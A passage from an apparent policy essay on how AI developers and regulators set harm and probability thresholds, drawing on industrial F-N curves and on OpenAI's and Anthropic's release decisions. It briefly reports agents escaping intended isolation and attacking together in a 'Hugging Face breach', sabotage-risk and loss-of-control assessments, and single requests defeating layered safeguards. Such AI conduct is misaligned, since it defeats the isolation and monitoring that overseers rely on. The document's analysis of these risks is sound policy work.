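The answer depends on how often the largest attacks occur, and AI could change that, because a pathogen spreads while a conventional bomb can kill only the people near it. If the exponent were −1.1 instead of −1.38, very large attacks would be much more common, and those with more than 2,000 deaths would account for about 70 per cent of the deaths instead of a quarter. OpenAI's threshold makes most sense if very large attacks are expected to be this common. That expectation is reasonable for biology but less so for chemical weapons, which OpenAI tracks in the same category, although it gives biology priority in testing because the potential harm is greater.

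A high severity threshold can also exclude whole categories of risk. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm, the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He reported that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended restoring the category. OpenAI's separate policies on manipulation do not adequately answer this objection, because they lack the framework's promise to withhold a model until safeguards are good enough.

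The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described incident reporting as a way to identify harms and deal with them before they grow into catastrophes. The July draft of SB 53 was better for that purpose than the law. It would have required a report whenever someone stole or tampered with a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and when a model first reached a danger threshold in the developer's own policy. Legislators later removed the second requirement and limited the first to cases of death or injury. Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 does little to make up for this, because a stolen model has no victims until someone uses it.

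### The case that the bar is too low

The opposite worry is that ordinary accidents can cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A crowded ferry can sink with more than 50 people on board, and a single hurricane often does more than $1 billion of damage. If a developer had to treat every event of that size as a potential catastrophe, it could focus on industrial accidents and fraud and neglect the chance of a pandemic. This concern is behind OpenAI's footnote, and the trade associations raise a version of it in their point about ransomware.

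The objection would be strong if SB 53 relied on the figure alone, but the law also requires a weapon, an unsupervised crime or a loss of control. If a model made an error in a ferry's navigation software and 200 people drowned, the death toll would be four times the threshold, but the risk of such an accident would fall outside the definition because the model would not have committed a crime or escaped anyone's control. The additional requirement already excludes most ordinary accidents. Raising the figure back to 100 would exclude few more of them, and it would also exclude a nerve-gas attack with 80 victims.

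How low a threshold can be set also depends on the consequences for a company that crosses it. SB 53 mostly requires documents, so covering a few extra risks only adds some pages to a developer's paperwork. A ban on release could cost the developer a product worth billions of dollars, which is a reason to reserve bans for larger harms. New York's changes fit that reasoning, intentionally or not, because the state lowered its casualty figure when it dropped its ban. California did the opposite with its dollar figure, which doubled between an earlier bill that included a ban and SB 53, which does not.

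## How much probability of severe harm is accepted

A severity threshold doesn't set a limit on risk, because it leaves out how likely the harm is. For decades, regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft have published limits that include a probability. Frontier AI developers mostly use words such as "acceptable" and "very low" instead.

### The F-N curve

A risk threshold such as "1,000 or more deaths, at no more than one in 100,000 a year" depends as much on the period as on the severity and the probability, since the same probability per decade would be ten times stricter.

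Most hazards can cause accidents of several sizes. Suppose that each year a chemical plant has a 5 in 100,000 chance of an accident that kills 60 people, a 2 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 200, and a 0.5 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 1,500. Engineers show these risks on an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people against N. Adding the chances together, starting from the largest accident, gives a frequency of 0.5 in 100,000 for 1,500 or more deaths, 2.5 in 100,000 for 200 or more, and 7.5 in 100,000 for 60 or more.

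A regulator can then draw a limit line that the curve should stay under. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the usual formula:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C is the frequency allowed for accidents that kill one or more people, and α determines how fast the limit tightens as the death toll rises. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α is 1, and a hundred times rarer if α is 2.

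### Britain's limit for 50 deaths

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set a limit for large industrial sites. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 also uses the figure of 50, though nothing in California's record suggests that legislators took it from Britain.

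HSE based the British number, its general criterion, on a judgment ministers made about industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Officials had studied the danger the installations posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the findings, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warned that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

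The criterion covers only one size of accident, and extending it to other sizes requires a value for α. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed that α is 1. C is then 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01, and the limit for 1,000 deaths is 0.01/1,000, or one in 100,000 a year. The hypothetical chemical plant would pass, because its frequency of 0.5 in 100,000 a year for 1,500 deaths is just under the limit of 0.67 in 100,000.

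An operator that meets the limit must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), unless the risk is already "broadly acceptable". The guidance put the broadly acceptable level a hundred times below the limit, at one in 10 million a year for 1,000 deaths. ALARP means adding safeguards until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE valued preventing one expected death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion to multiply this by up to 10, so an operator close to the limit might have to spend up to £16.5 million for each expected death it could prevent.

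Risks to large groups above the upper line were called "intolerable", but HSE wrote that its policy was not to enforce reductions where the only concern was the number of people who might die at once. Instead, it asked companies to make cheap improvements voluntarily.

### The stricter Dutch rule

The Netherlands uses C = 0.001 and α = 2 for industrial sites. An accident that kills 1,000 people should then happen no more than once in a billion years, a limit 10,000 times stricter than the British figure. The hypothetical plant would exceed the Dutch limit for 1,500 deaths by a factor of about 11,000.

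| Deaths, N or more | British limit | British "broadly acceptable" level | Dutch reference line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 25 billion |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 trillion |

The squared term reflects a dislike of very large accidents. According to the TU Delft textbook, the loss of 1,000 people in one explosion may disturb the public more than 1,000 separate deaths in traffic. The textbook also shows how the square can arise from a national limit on risk, under which the expected number of deaths a year plus three times its standard deviation must stay below a fixed total. For a rare accident that kills N people with probability P, the standard deviation is about N√P. Keeping N√P constant requires P to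 fall with the square of N.

This derivation is also a reason not to copy a limit from one industry to another. The Dutch line corresponds to a national total shared among 1,000 installations. If only five AI developers shared the same total, each could have a C of 0.2 instead of 0.001, and its limit for 1,000 deaths would be one in 5 million a year. That is 200 times looser than the limit for a Dutch installation and 50 times stricter than the British limit.

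The Dutch line is a reference rather than a ban. Authorities may approve a site that exceeds it, but they must give reasons for any approval, even of a site that does not. The Danish EPA (2009), Denmark's environmental regulator, reported that European practice had converged on the same line. By the time of the withdrawn guidance, however, research had questioned the extra weight given to large accidents, and Britain's HSE preferred to use the expected number of deaths.

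### Nuclear power and aviation

For accidents that kill 100 or more people, Britain's nuclear regulator sets an upper level of one in 100,000 a year and an objective of one in 10 million. The British line for chemical sites would allow 100 deaths at one in 10,000 a year, so the nuclear upper level is ten times stricter. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a figure of about one in 10,000 a year per reactor for core damage, and its 1986 policy suggested one in a million for a large release of radioactive material.

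Under US civil aviation guidance from 1988, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Regulators started from the past rate of serious accidents, which was about one per million flight-hours. Faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each.

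A limit on accidents per flight hour allows more accidents as people fly more, and a limit for AI would have the same problem if it applied to each use. At a trillion conversations a year, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year.

These targets vary too much to give AI developers a common standard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the country and industry. A developer that wanted to follow "industry practice" would still have to choose among targets that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

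### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argue that companies should define risk thresholds and use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds. A developer would first choose a tolerable chance of, say, 1,000 deaths, then model how an attack might happen and work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Koessler and colleagues do not propose a number for AI.

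They see several advantages in this. Developers could treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, because deaths and dollars, unlike test scores, are comparable across risks. A limit fixed in advance would be harder for a company to adjust to suit its results. Regulators could also set the limit and leave companies free to find the cheapest way to meet it.

The main argument against the proposal is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A strict limit would also give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which the uncertainty would make easy to defend. Choosing a limit also involves moral questions, such as how much weight to give future generations or the benefits of a new medicine. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already answer these questions implicitly each time they release a model. As a compromise, they propose that risk thresholds should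 inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. For example, an estimate above the limit could oblige a company to tell its board or run further tests.

Any numerical limit would also need a defined scope. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three rocket launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). The regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same. If an AI developer accepted a risk of one in 100,000 a year separately for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it would be accepting three in 100,000 overall. The choice of period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would not cover a weapon that takes three years to build.

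SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published a more detailed scheme in 2025. Under it, a developer states its risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and severity per unit of time, and then translates it into pairs of measurable indicators. For instance, if a model scores above a certain level on a virology test, its filters must block a certain share of dangerous requests. The developer has to show that each pair keeps the risk within the tolerance. This makes the link between a test result and a death toll explicit, but SaferAI leaves the choice of tolerance to others.

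Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also published recommendations on intolerable risks in 2025, advising developers to leave wide safety margins. As Ziosi and colleagues note, the recommendations cover harms that are hard to count in deaths, including deception, discrimination and socioeconomic harm. The recommended thresholds mostly concern how a model behaves and what it can do, so they do not give a yearly probability of mass death either.

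In December 2025, commenting on the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell asked companies for proof that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. He described this as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. It is a hundred times stricter than the American guideline for a large release of radiation, but the harm could be far larger. On the British line, one in a hundred million is the limit for an accident that kills a million people. If all 8 billion people died, the limit would be one in 800 billion.

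There is a disputed precedent for setting a tolerance for the end of the world. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped work if the chance of the bomb destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. The physicist Hans Bethe later said that she had misunderstood Compton and that the physicists had found the event impossible. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology revived the story in 2025, when he urged AI companies to calculate the odds of losing control of superhuman systems before building them.

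### What developers say instead

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to reducing risk to an "acceptable level". Neither company says what probability of severe harm would meet its standard.

xAI did publish a number in August 2025, when it said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as dangerous questions about biology. This is a test score rather than a risk tolerance. If each attempt had an independent one in 20 chance of success, a user who rephrased a question 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. How many deaths might follow depends on who is asking.

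Anthropic used to promise to reduce the absolute risk from its models to "acceptable levels". Its current policy, version 3.4, instead describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends making a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe. A relative increase means little without the starting level, because tripling a one in a billion chance adds almost no risk, while tripling a one in 100 chance adds a great deal.

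The policy also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In each one, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, but it does not have to state a probability. In a separate report published in February 2026, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview again described the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

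A reader can learn from this that the risk went up, but not by how much. One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 per cent a year, which for an event with 5,000 deaths would be 5,000 times the British limit. Another might take it to mean one in a million a year, which would be within the limit.

### What AI leaders expect

AI leaders have been more willing to give numbers in interviews. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk of xAI has spoken of a 20 per cent chance of annihilation. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years.

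Hinton's estimate is the easiest to compare with a safety target because it specifies a time period. Spread evenly over that period, it comes to between 0.35 and 0.74 per cent a year. The lower figure is 350,000 times Russell's proposed limit. Amodei gave no period, and "really badly" could include outcomes well short of extinction. If his 25 per cent applied to the next 20 years, it would be about 1.4 per cent a year.

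These forecasts cover the whole world, so they do not show what risk any one company accepts from its own models. Amodei could consistently believe that the danger is 25 per cent and that Anthropic reduces it. But no regulator would license a reactor whose operator described its prospects this way, and the companies have not explained how a one-in-four forecast fits with risks they describe as very low.

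### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

The usual reason for avoiding numbers is that they would be guesses, because there have been few serious AI incidents to learn from and researchers do not fully understand why models fail. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about potential attackers.

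Nuclear regulators heard a similar objection. HSE recalled that many experts thought numerical estimates of nuclear risk were too uncertain, and too difficult for most people to grasp, but it published an account of the risks anyway. Five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, against the American goal of one per 10,000. The comparison is rough, since the Soviet reactor never had to meet the American goal, but it suggests that the numbers were too optimistic by a small factor rather than meaningless.

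AI lacks those 20,000 years of experience, so researchers break an attack into steps and estimate AI's effect on each one. Ziosi and colleagues' method starts with representative attacks, such as a criminal group using ransomware against small companies. Researchers estimate how often such attacks occur and succeed without AI. They then use a model's scores on hacking tests to estimate how much it would help attackers at each step, and combine the results into an overall risk estimate.

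SaferAI applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack in 2025. For each one, its researchers estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. They asked human experts for estimates over several rounds, and also used language models to simulate experts. They then drew values at random from the estimated ranges many thousands of times to see how the uncertainties combined. In these risk models, AI made attacks faster and more effective and let attackers reach more targets. The weakest step is inferring real attacks from test scores, because it rests on judgment, and simulated experts cannot supply evidence that the human experts lack.

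The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. The institute reported in 2025 that a model had already reached that level. The median estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI models had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory.

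Even at that last figure, AI adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, or one in 1,000, a year. The British industrial limit would allow an accident of that size only once in 10 million years. The experts may be far too pessimistic, and the median hides their disagreements. But if they are roughly right, safeguards that remove more than nine-tenths of the added risk would still leave it at 10,000 times the limit.

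Experiments can narrow some of the ranges. In a trial with mid-2025 models, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks related to making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those using only the internet. A further analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Later models are considerably more capable.

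### What wide error ranges still settle

In the pathogen example from the first section, a model raised the yearly chance of an outbreak by 4 in 10,000, and safeguards cut that to 4 in 100,000. The developer's limit was 1 in 100,000. Suppose that the number of attackers and the model's effect on their success could each be ten times higher or lower. If these two errors are independent, together they give a range of about 26 times higher or lower.

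Without safeguards, the increase would then be between about one in 65,000 and one in 100. Every value in that range is above the limit, so the developer knows it needs safeguards even though its estimate is very poor. With safeguards whose effectiveness is uncertain by a factor of three, the range runs from about one in 780,000 to one in 800. The limit falls inside this range, so the developer cannot tell from the range alone whether the model is safe enough.

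Averaging over the range would resolve the doubt, but the high values would dominate the average. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average risk is about one in 2,800, nearly nine times the central estimate and 35 times the limit. A developer that compares only its central estimate with its limit will understate the risk, by more when the estimate is more uncertain.

Estimates for loss of control are harder still because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, there is no historical record. Experience could not confirm Russell's figure, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event happens less than once in 100 million years would take about 300 million years of observation without one. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by combining independent parts. Three systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours will all fail in the same hour only once in a billion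 hours, provided nothing can disable them together.

AI safeguards may not fail independently. One cleverly worded request could get past both a model's training and the filter that checks its answers. In the Hugging Face breach, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another attacked together. An estimate that multiplied each agent's chance of misbehaving alone would not have accounted for them acting together.

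## From a harm figure to a release decision

Nobody can yet supply the probabilities needed to apply a risk threshold, but developers release new models every few months, so they rely on a series of judgments instead. A threat model describes how a severe harm could come about, and a capability threshold defines what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm more likely. Tests show whether a particular model can do it. The developer then chooses safeguards and decides whether to release the model. OpenAI has published rules for each of these steps, so its biological category shows how a developer gets from the figure of thousands of deaths to a release decision.

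### From thousands of deaths to one novice

OpenAI first uses the harm figure to decide whether a field belongs in its Preparedness Framework. Biology qualifies because an epidemic could kill thousands. The company then writes a threat model. At the High level, the danger it describes is that non-state terrorists will attack more often, and with a better chance of success, using known biological or chemical agents.

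That description has no minimum death toll, and neither does the capability threshold that follows from it, which is that a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI could lower "thousands" to "hundreds", or raise it to hundreds of thousands, and biology would still qualify under the same novice test. At the higher figure, chemical weapons might no longer qualify.

OpenAI still has to decide how much help is "meaningful". Suppose novices have a 2 per cent chance of making a certain pathogen with the tools of 2021, and a model raises this to 3 per cent. That is 50 per cent more successes, but 97 of every 100 attempts still fail. The framework gives no ratio or percentage for deciding whether such a model is High.

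### From a test score to a decision

The tests cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest the model may have reached a level. The company can add slower studies, such as laboratory trials with human volunteers.

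OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, so a score alone does not determine the rating. If a model scored 82 on a test with an indicative threshold of 80, but had seen some of the questions in training, the group could reasonably conclude for or against the higher rating.

For a High model, OpenAI lists the ways deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and sets how effective each safeguard must be. It might train the model to refuse, monitor users and cut them off, or give access only to people it trusts. If it requires a filter to stop, say, 95 per cent of dangerous requests, it cannot derive that percentage from a death toll alone. In the pathogen example, the developer could calculate that safeguards had to remove 97.5 per cent of the added risk only because it had set a limit of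 one in 100,000 a year. Without such a limit, OpenAI could defend either 95 or 99.9 per cent as a reading of "sufficiently minimize".

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safeguards Report must assess the residual risk of severe harm. The framework does not require a probability, though this would be the natural place for one. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and can recommend release or ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

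### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It said it could not rule out that the model crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model did. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model.

The evidence included a trial in which small groups had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic judged this close enough to its level of concern that it could not rule out the danger. The trial measured the quality of written plans. To estimate harm from the result, Anthropic would also have needed to know how many people would try, how many good plans would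 work in a laboratory, and how many people each weapon would kill. Its published case for the safeguards did not include those numbers, and by then its policy no longer had a harm figure to compare an estimate with.

The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous exchanges about weapons in real time, and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic had room for judgment here too. Eight days before the release, the revision took effect that narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 security had to guard against.

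OpenAI reached a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In June 2025, OpenAI had warned that its models were approaching High in biology. When it launched the agent on 17 July, it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High and applied the matching safeguards, including automated monitoring of conversations about biology. Again, the company judged a capability and published no estimate of how many attacks or deaths the agent might add.

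Both companies applied these levels without proof that their models had reached them, which is sensible when a wrong guess could kill people. The precaution was also affordable, because the developer had to add filters and security but could then still sell the product. OpenAI's Critical level is harder to apply as a precaution, because the policy requires a halt at that level.

### Astra and the instruction to halt

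For Critical models in every tracked category, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had tightened the model's security requirements and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements, but a significant number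 of workloads remained paused. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, 27 days after its first announcement.

That was a partial pause, and whether it satisfied the policy depends on how one reads "specified". OpenAI can argue that it complied, because the required halt lasts only until the standards exist, and it had set requirements for Astra by the time it announced its doubts. Work that met those requirements could therefore continue. OpenAI also acted before it was sure of the rating, which the instruction does not clearly require.

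The case against OpenAI is that it wrote the Critical standard too late. In 2025, it wrote in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level. Version 2, which still applied, required a halt until a Critical standard existed and did not contain one. OpenAI therefore wrote the requirements when it already had the model they were meant to govern and was losing time and money to the pause. A standard written in 2025 would have been less exposed to that pressure. The literal reading of the policy favours OpenAI, but anyone who took it as a promise that work would stop was entitled to expect more.

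OpenAI restricted the release. Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of "alpha testers" would have full access to Astra's cyber capabilities, while OpenAI was courting customers who wanted its models for defence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions in the widely released version. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

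The Critical rating, like the two decisions of 2025, is a finding about capability. The framework warns that hacking ability at this level could lead to catastrophe if someone used it against military or industrial systems, but it does not specify how large the catastrophe would be. For cyberattacks, the relevant part of the severe-harm definition would usually be the dollar figure, and the rating does not depend on whether Astra could help cause $1 billion or $500 billion of damage. The Michael Dukakis Institute credited OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest, but pointed out that OpenAI set the Critical threshold and the scale and made the assessment itself.

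### Measuring risk against competitors

Nick Mo, an executive at Ridge Security, thought the restrictions on Astra were pointless. He told Infosecurity Magazine that freely available models already had similar capabilities and that criminals were using versions with the refusals removed. If he is right, Astra's marginal risk is close to zero, and withholding it protects hardly anyone. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it had not rated any of its earlier models at this level.

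OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

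When OpenAI published the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". This comparison overstates the change, because the old limit applied to a model's risk score after safeguards, while High and Critical now describe what a model can do before safeguards. Still, OpenAI did replace a fixed limit with one that can change in response to a competitor's behaviour.

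How far OpenAI can lower its safeguards is unclear. Suppose its filters stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50 per cent. OpenAI could cut its rate to 60 per cent and still be more protective. It would then have to argue that attackers already had the rival's model, so the overall risk had barely changed. That may be true of a determined attacker who compares products, but is much less likely to be true of an angry teenager who uses whichever chatbot is already on his phone.

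Even without invoking this clause, OpenAI takes account of rivals, because its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework therefore compares a model's help to novices with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, but can compare the remaining risk with whatever is on the market now.

A moving baseline allows risk to rise in small steps. If each new release adds 10 per cent to the existing risk, and every developer considers 10 per cent too little to matter, ten releases multiply the original risk by 2.6. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, found that several measured risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards collectively over time. Probably nothing would stop this drift unless someone also tracked the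 total risk.

### Ten developers at half a per cent

If ten developers each have an independent 0.5 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the probability that none of them does so in a given year is 0.995^10, or about 95.1 per cent. Their combined risk is therefore about 4.9 per cent a year, or about 39 per cent over ten years.

Each developer could truthfully say that its contribution is small. If one shut down, the total risk would fall from 4.9 to 4.4 per cent. If one instead cut its risk to a tenth of its current level, the total would be about 4.5 per cent. If nine made that cut and the last did nothing, the total would be just under 1 per cent, and the last developer would account for more than half of it.

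The incentives are worse when models are close substitutes. Suppose the 4.9 per cent risk comes entirely from terrorists who could use any of the ten models equally well. If one developer withdrew its model, the terrorists would switch to another, so each developer can correctly put its marginal risk at zero. Yet the world still faces a 4.9 per cent risk each year, which would disappear if all ten developers withdrew together.

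### Anthropic's two lists

Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its old promise to keep risk below acceptable levels implied that it would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing for themselves, compare the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They explain that the first list includes keeping at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds. The industry list includes security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment. Anthropic will adopt such measures if others do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises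 a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when they are more effective and cost about the same.

Anthropic argues that a careful developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In the ten-developer example, a company that keeps developing adds 0.5 points of risk. It makes up for this only if its research and influence cut the other nine developers' combined 4.5 points of risk by about a ninth. A cut that large could be realistic if rivals copy its safeguards, but continuing makes things worse if they mostly copy its capabilities. Anthropic has not published an estimate of either effect, so its argument rests on a belief about its own influence, which any company has a strong incentive to think is large.

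The old promise to pause was also weaker than it sounded. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions for competitive reasons only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to allow Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, though Anthropic let people believe that the pause was binding.

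They disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. By its own account, Anthropic would have lost its position if it had honoured the promise to pause. If it had kept the promise but used the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They also take seriously Anthropic's complaint that the old policy gave a company a reason not to declare a dangerous capability, because declaring one would require it to pause.

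Still, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will use it as an excuse. They think a Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable but justified a release anyway would cause less alarm than a pause. They add that a company convinced that only collective action works should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic had.

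Version 3.0 does restrict arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, must approve the report. The reports must also cover overall risk as well as marginal risk. In the ten-developer example, Anthropic would publish the overall risk of 4.9 per cent alongside the marginal risk of 0.5 per cent, if it chose to give numbers.

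### A limit on capability itself

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed addressing the same problem through limits shared by all developers. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The post cites OpenAI's September pause in training and testing, which it says put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, as a reason for common rules. It gives no figures for deaths or damage.

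The proposed yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and lower is better. A model that always narrowed the next token down to two equally likely candidates would have a perplexity of 2. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's figures as logarithms. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

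Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, and writes that he does not know what they will be. That uncertainty is the best argument for his approach. The chain that starts with a harm figure requires someone to imagine the harm, the attacker, and the help the attacker would need, so it offers no protection against a danger nobody has thought of. A limit on general capability could stop development before anyone knows which danger comes next. Pachocki would hold developers at the first limit until they could understand and monitor models better, for instance with a successor to the tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

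Perplexity, however, misses some gains in capability. It measures pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same score. In that time, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and first treated a model as High in biology. A limit based on perplexity alone would probably have missed the change that led OpenAI to add its biological safeguards, so the "other evaluations" in the proposal are important.

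Pachocki lists other weaknesses. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger jumps in ability. A limit that looks only slightly looser could therefore permit a far more capable model. The Greek technology site Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's figures come from predicting its own internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A METR staff member, speaking personally, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone, since much of the recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

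Pachocki's essay also did not specify what milestone developers would have to reach before resuming development, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, Reuters found, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The later post by Altman and Brockman is slightly more specific, making the ability to monitor a model the test for passing the first threshold, but it does not give the score at which that threshold would be set.

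## Whether the thresholds reflect recoverability

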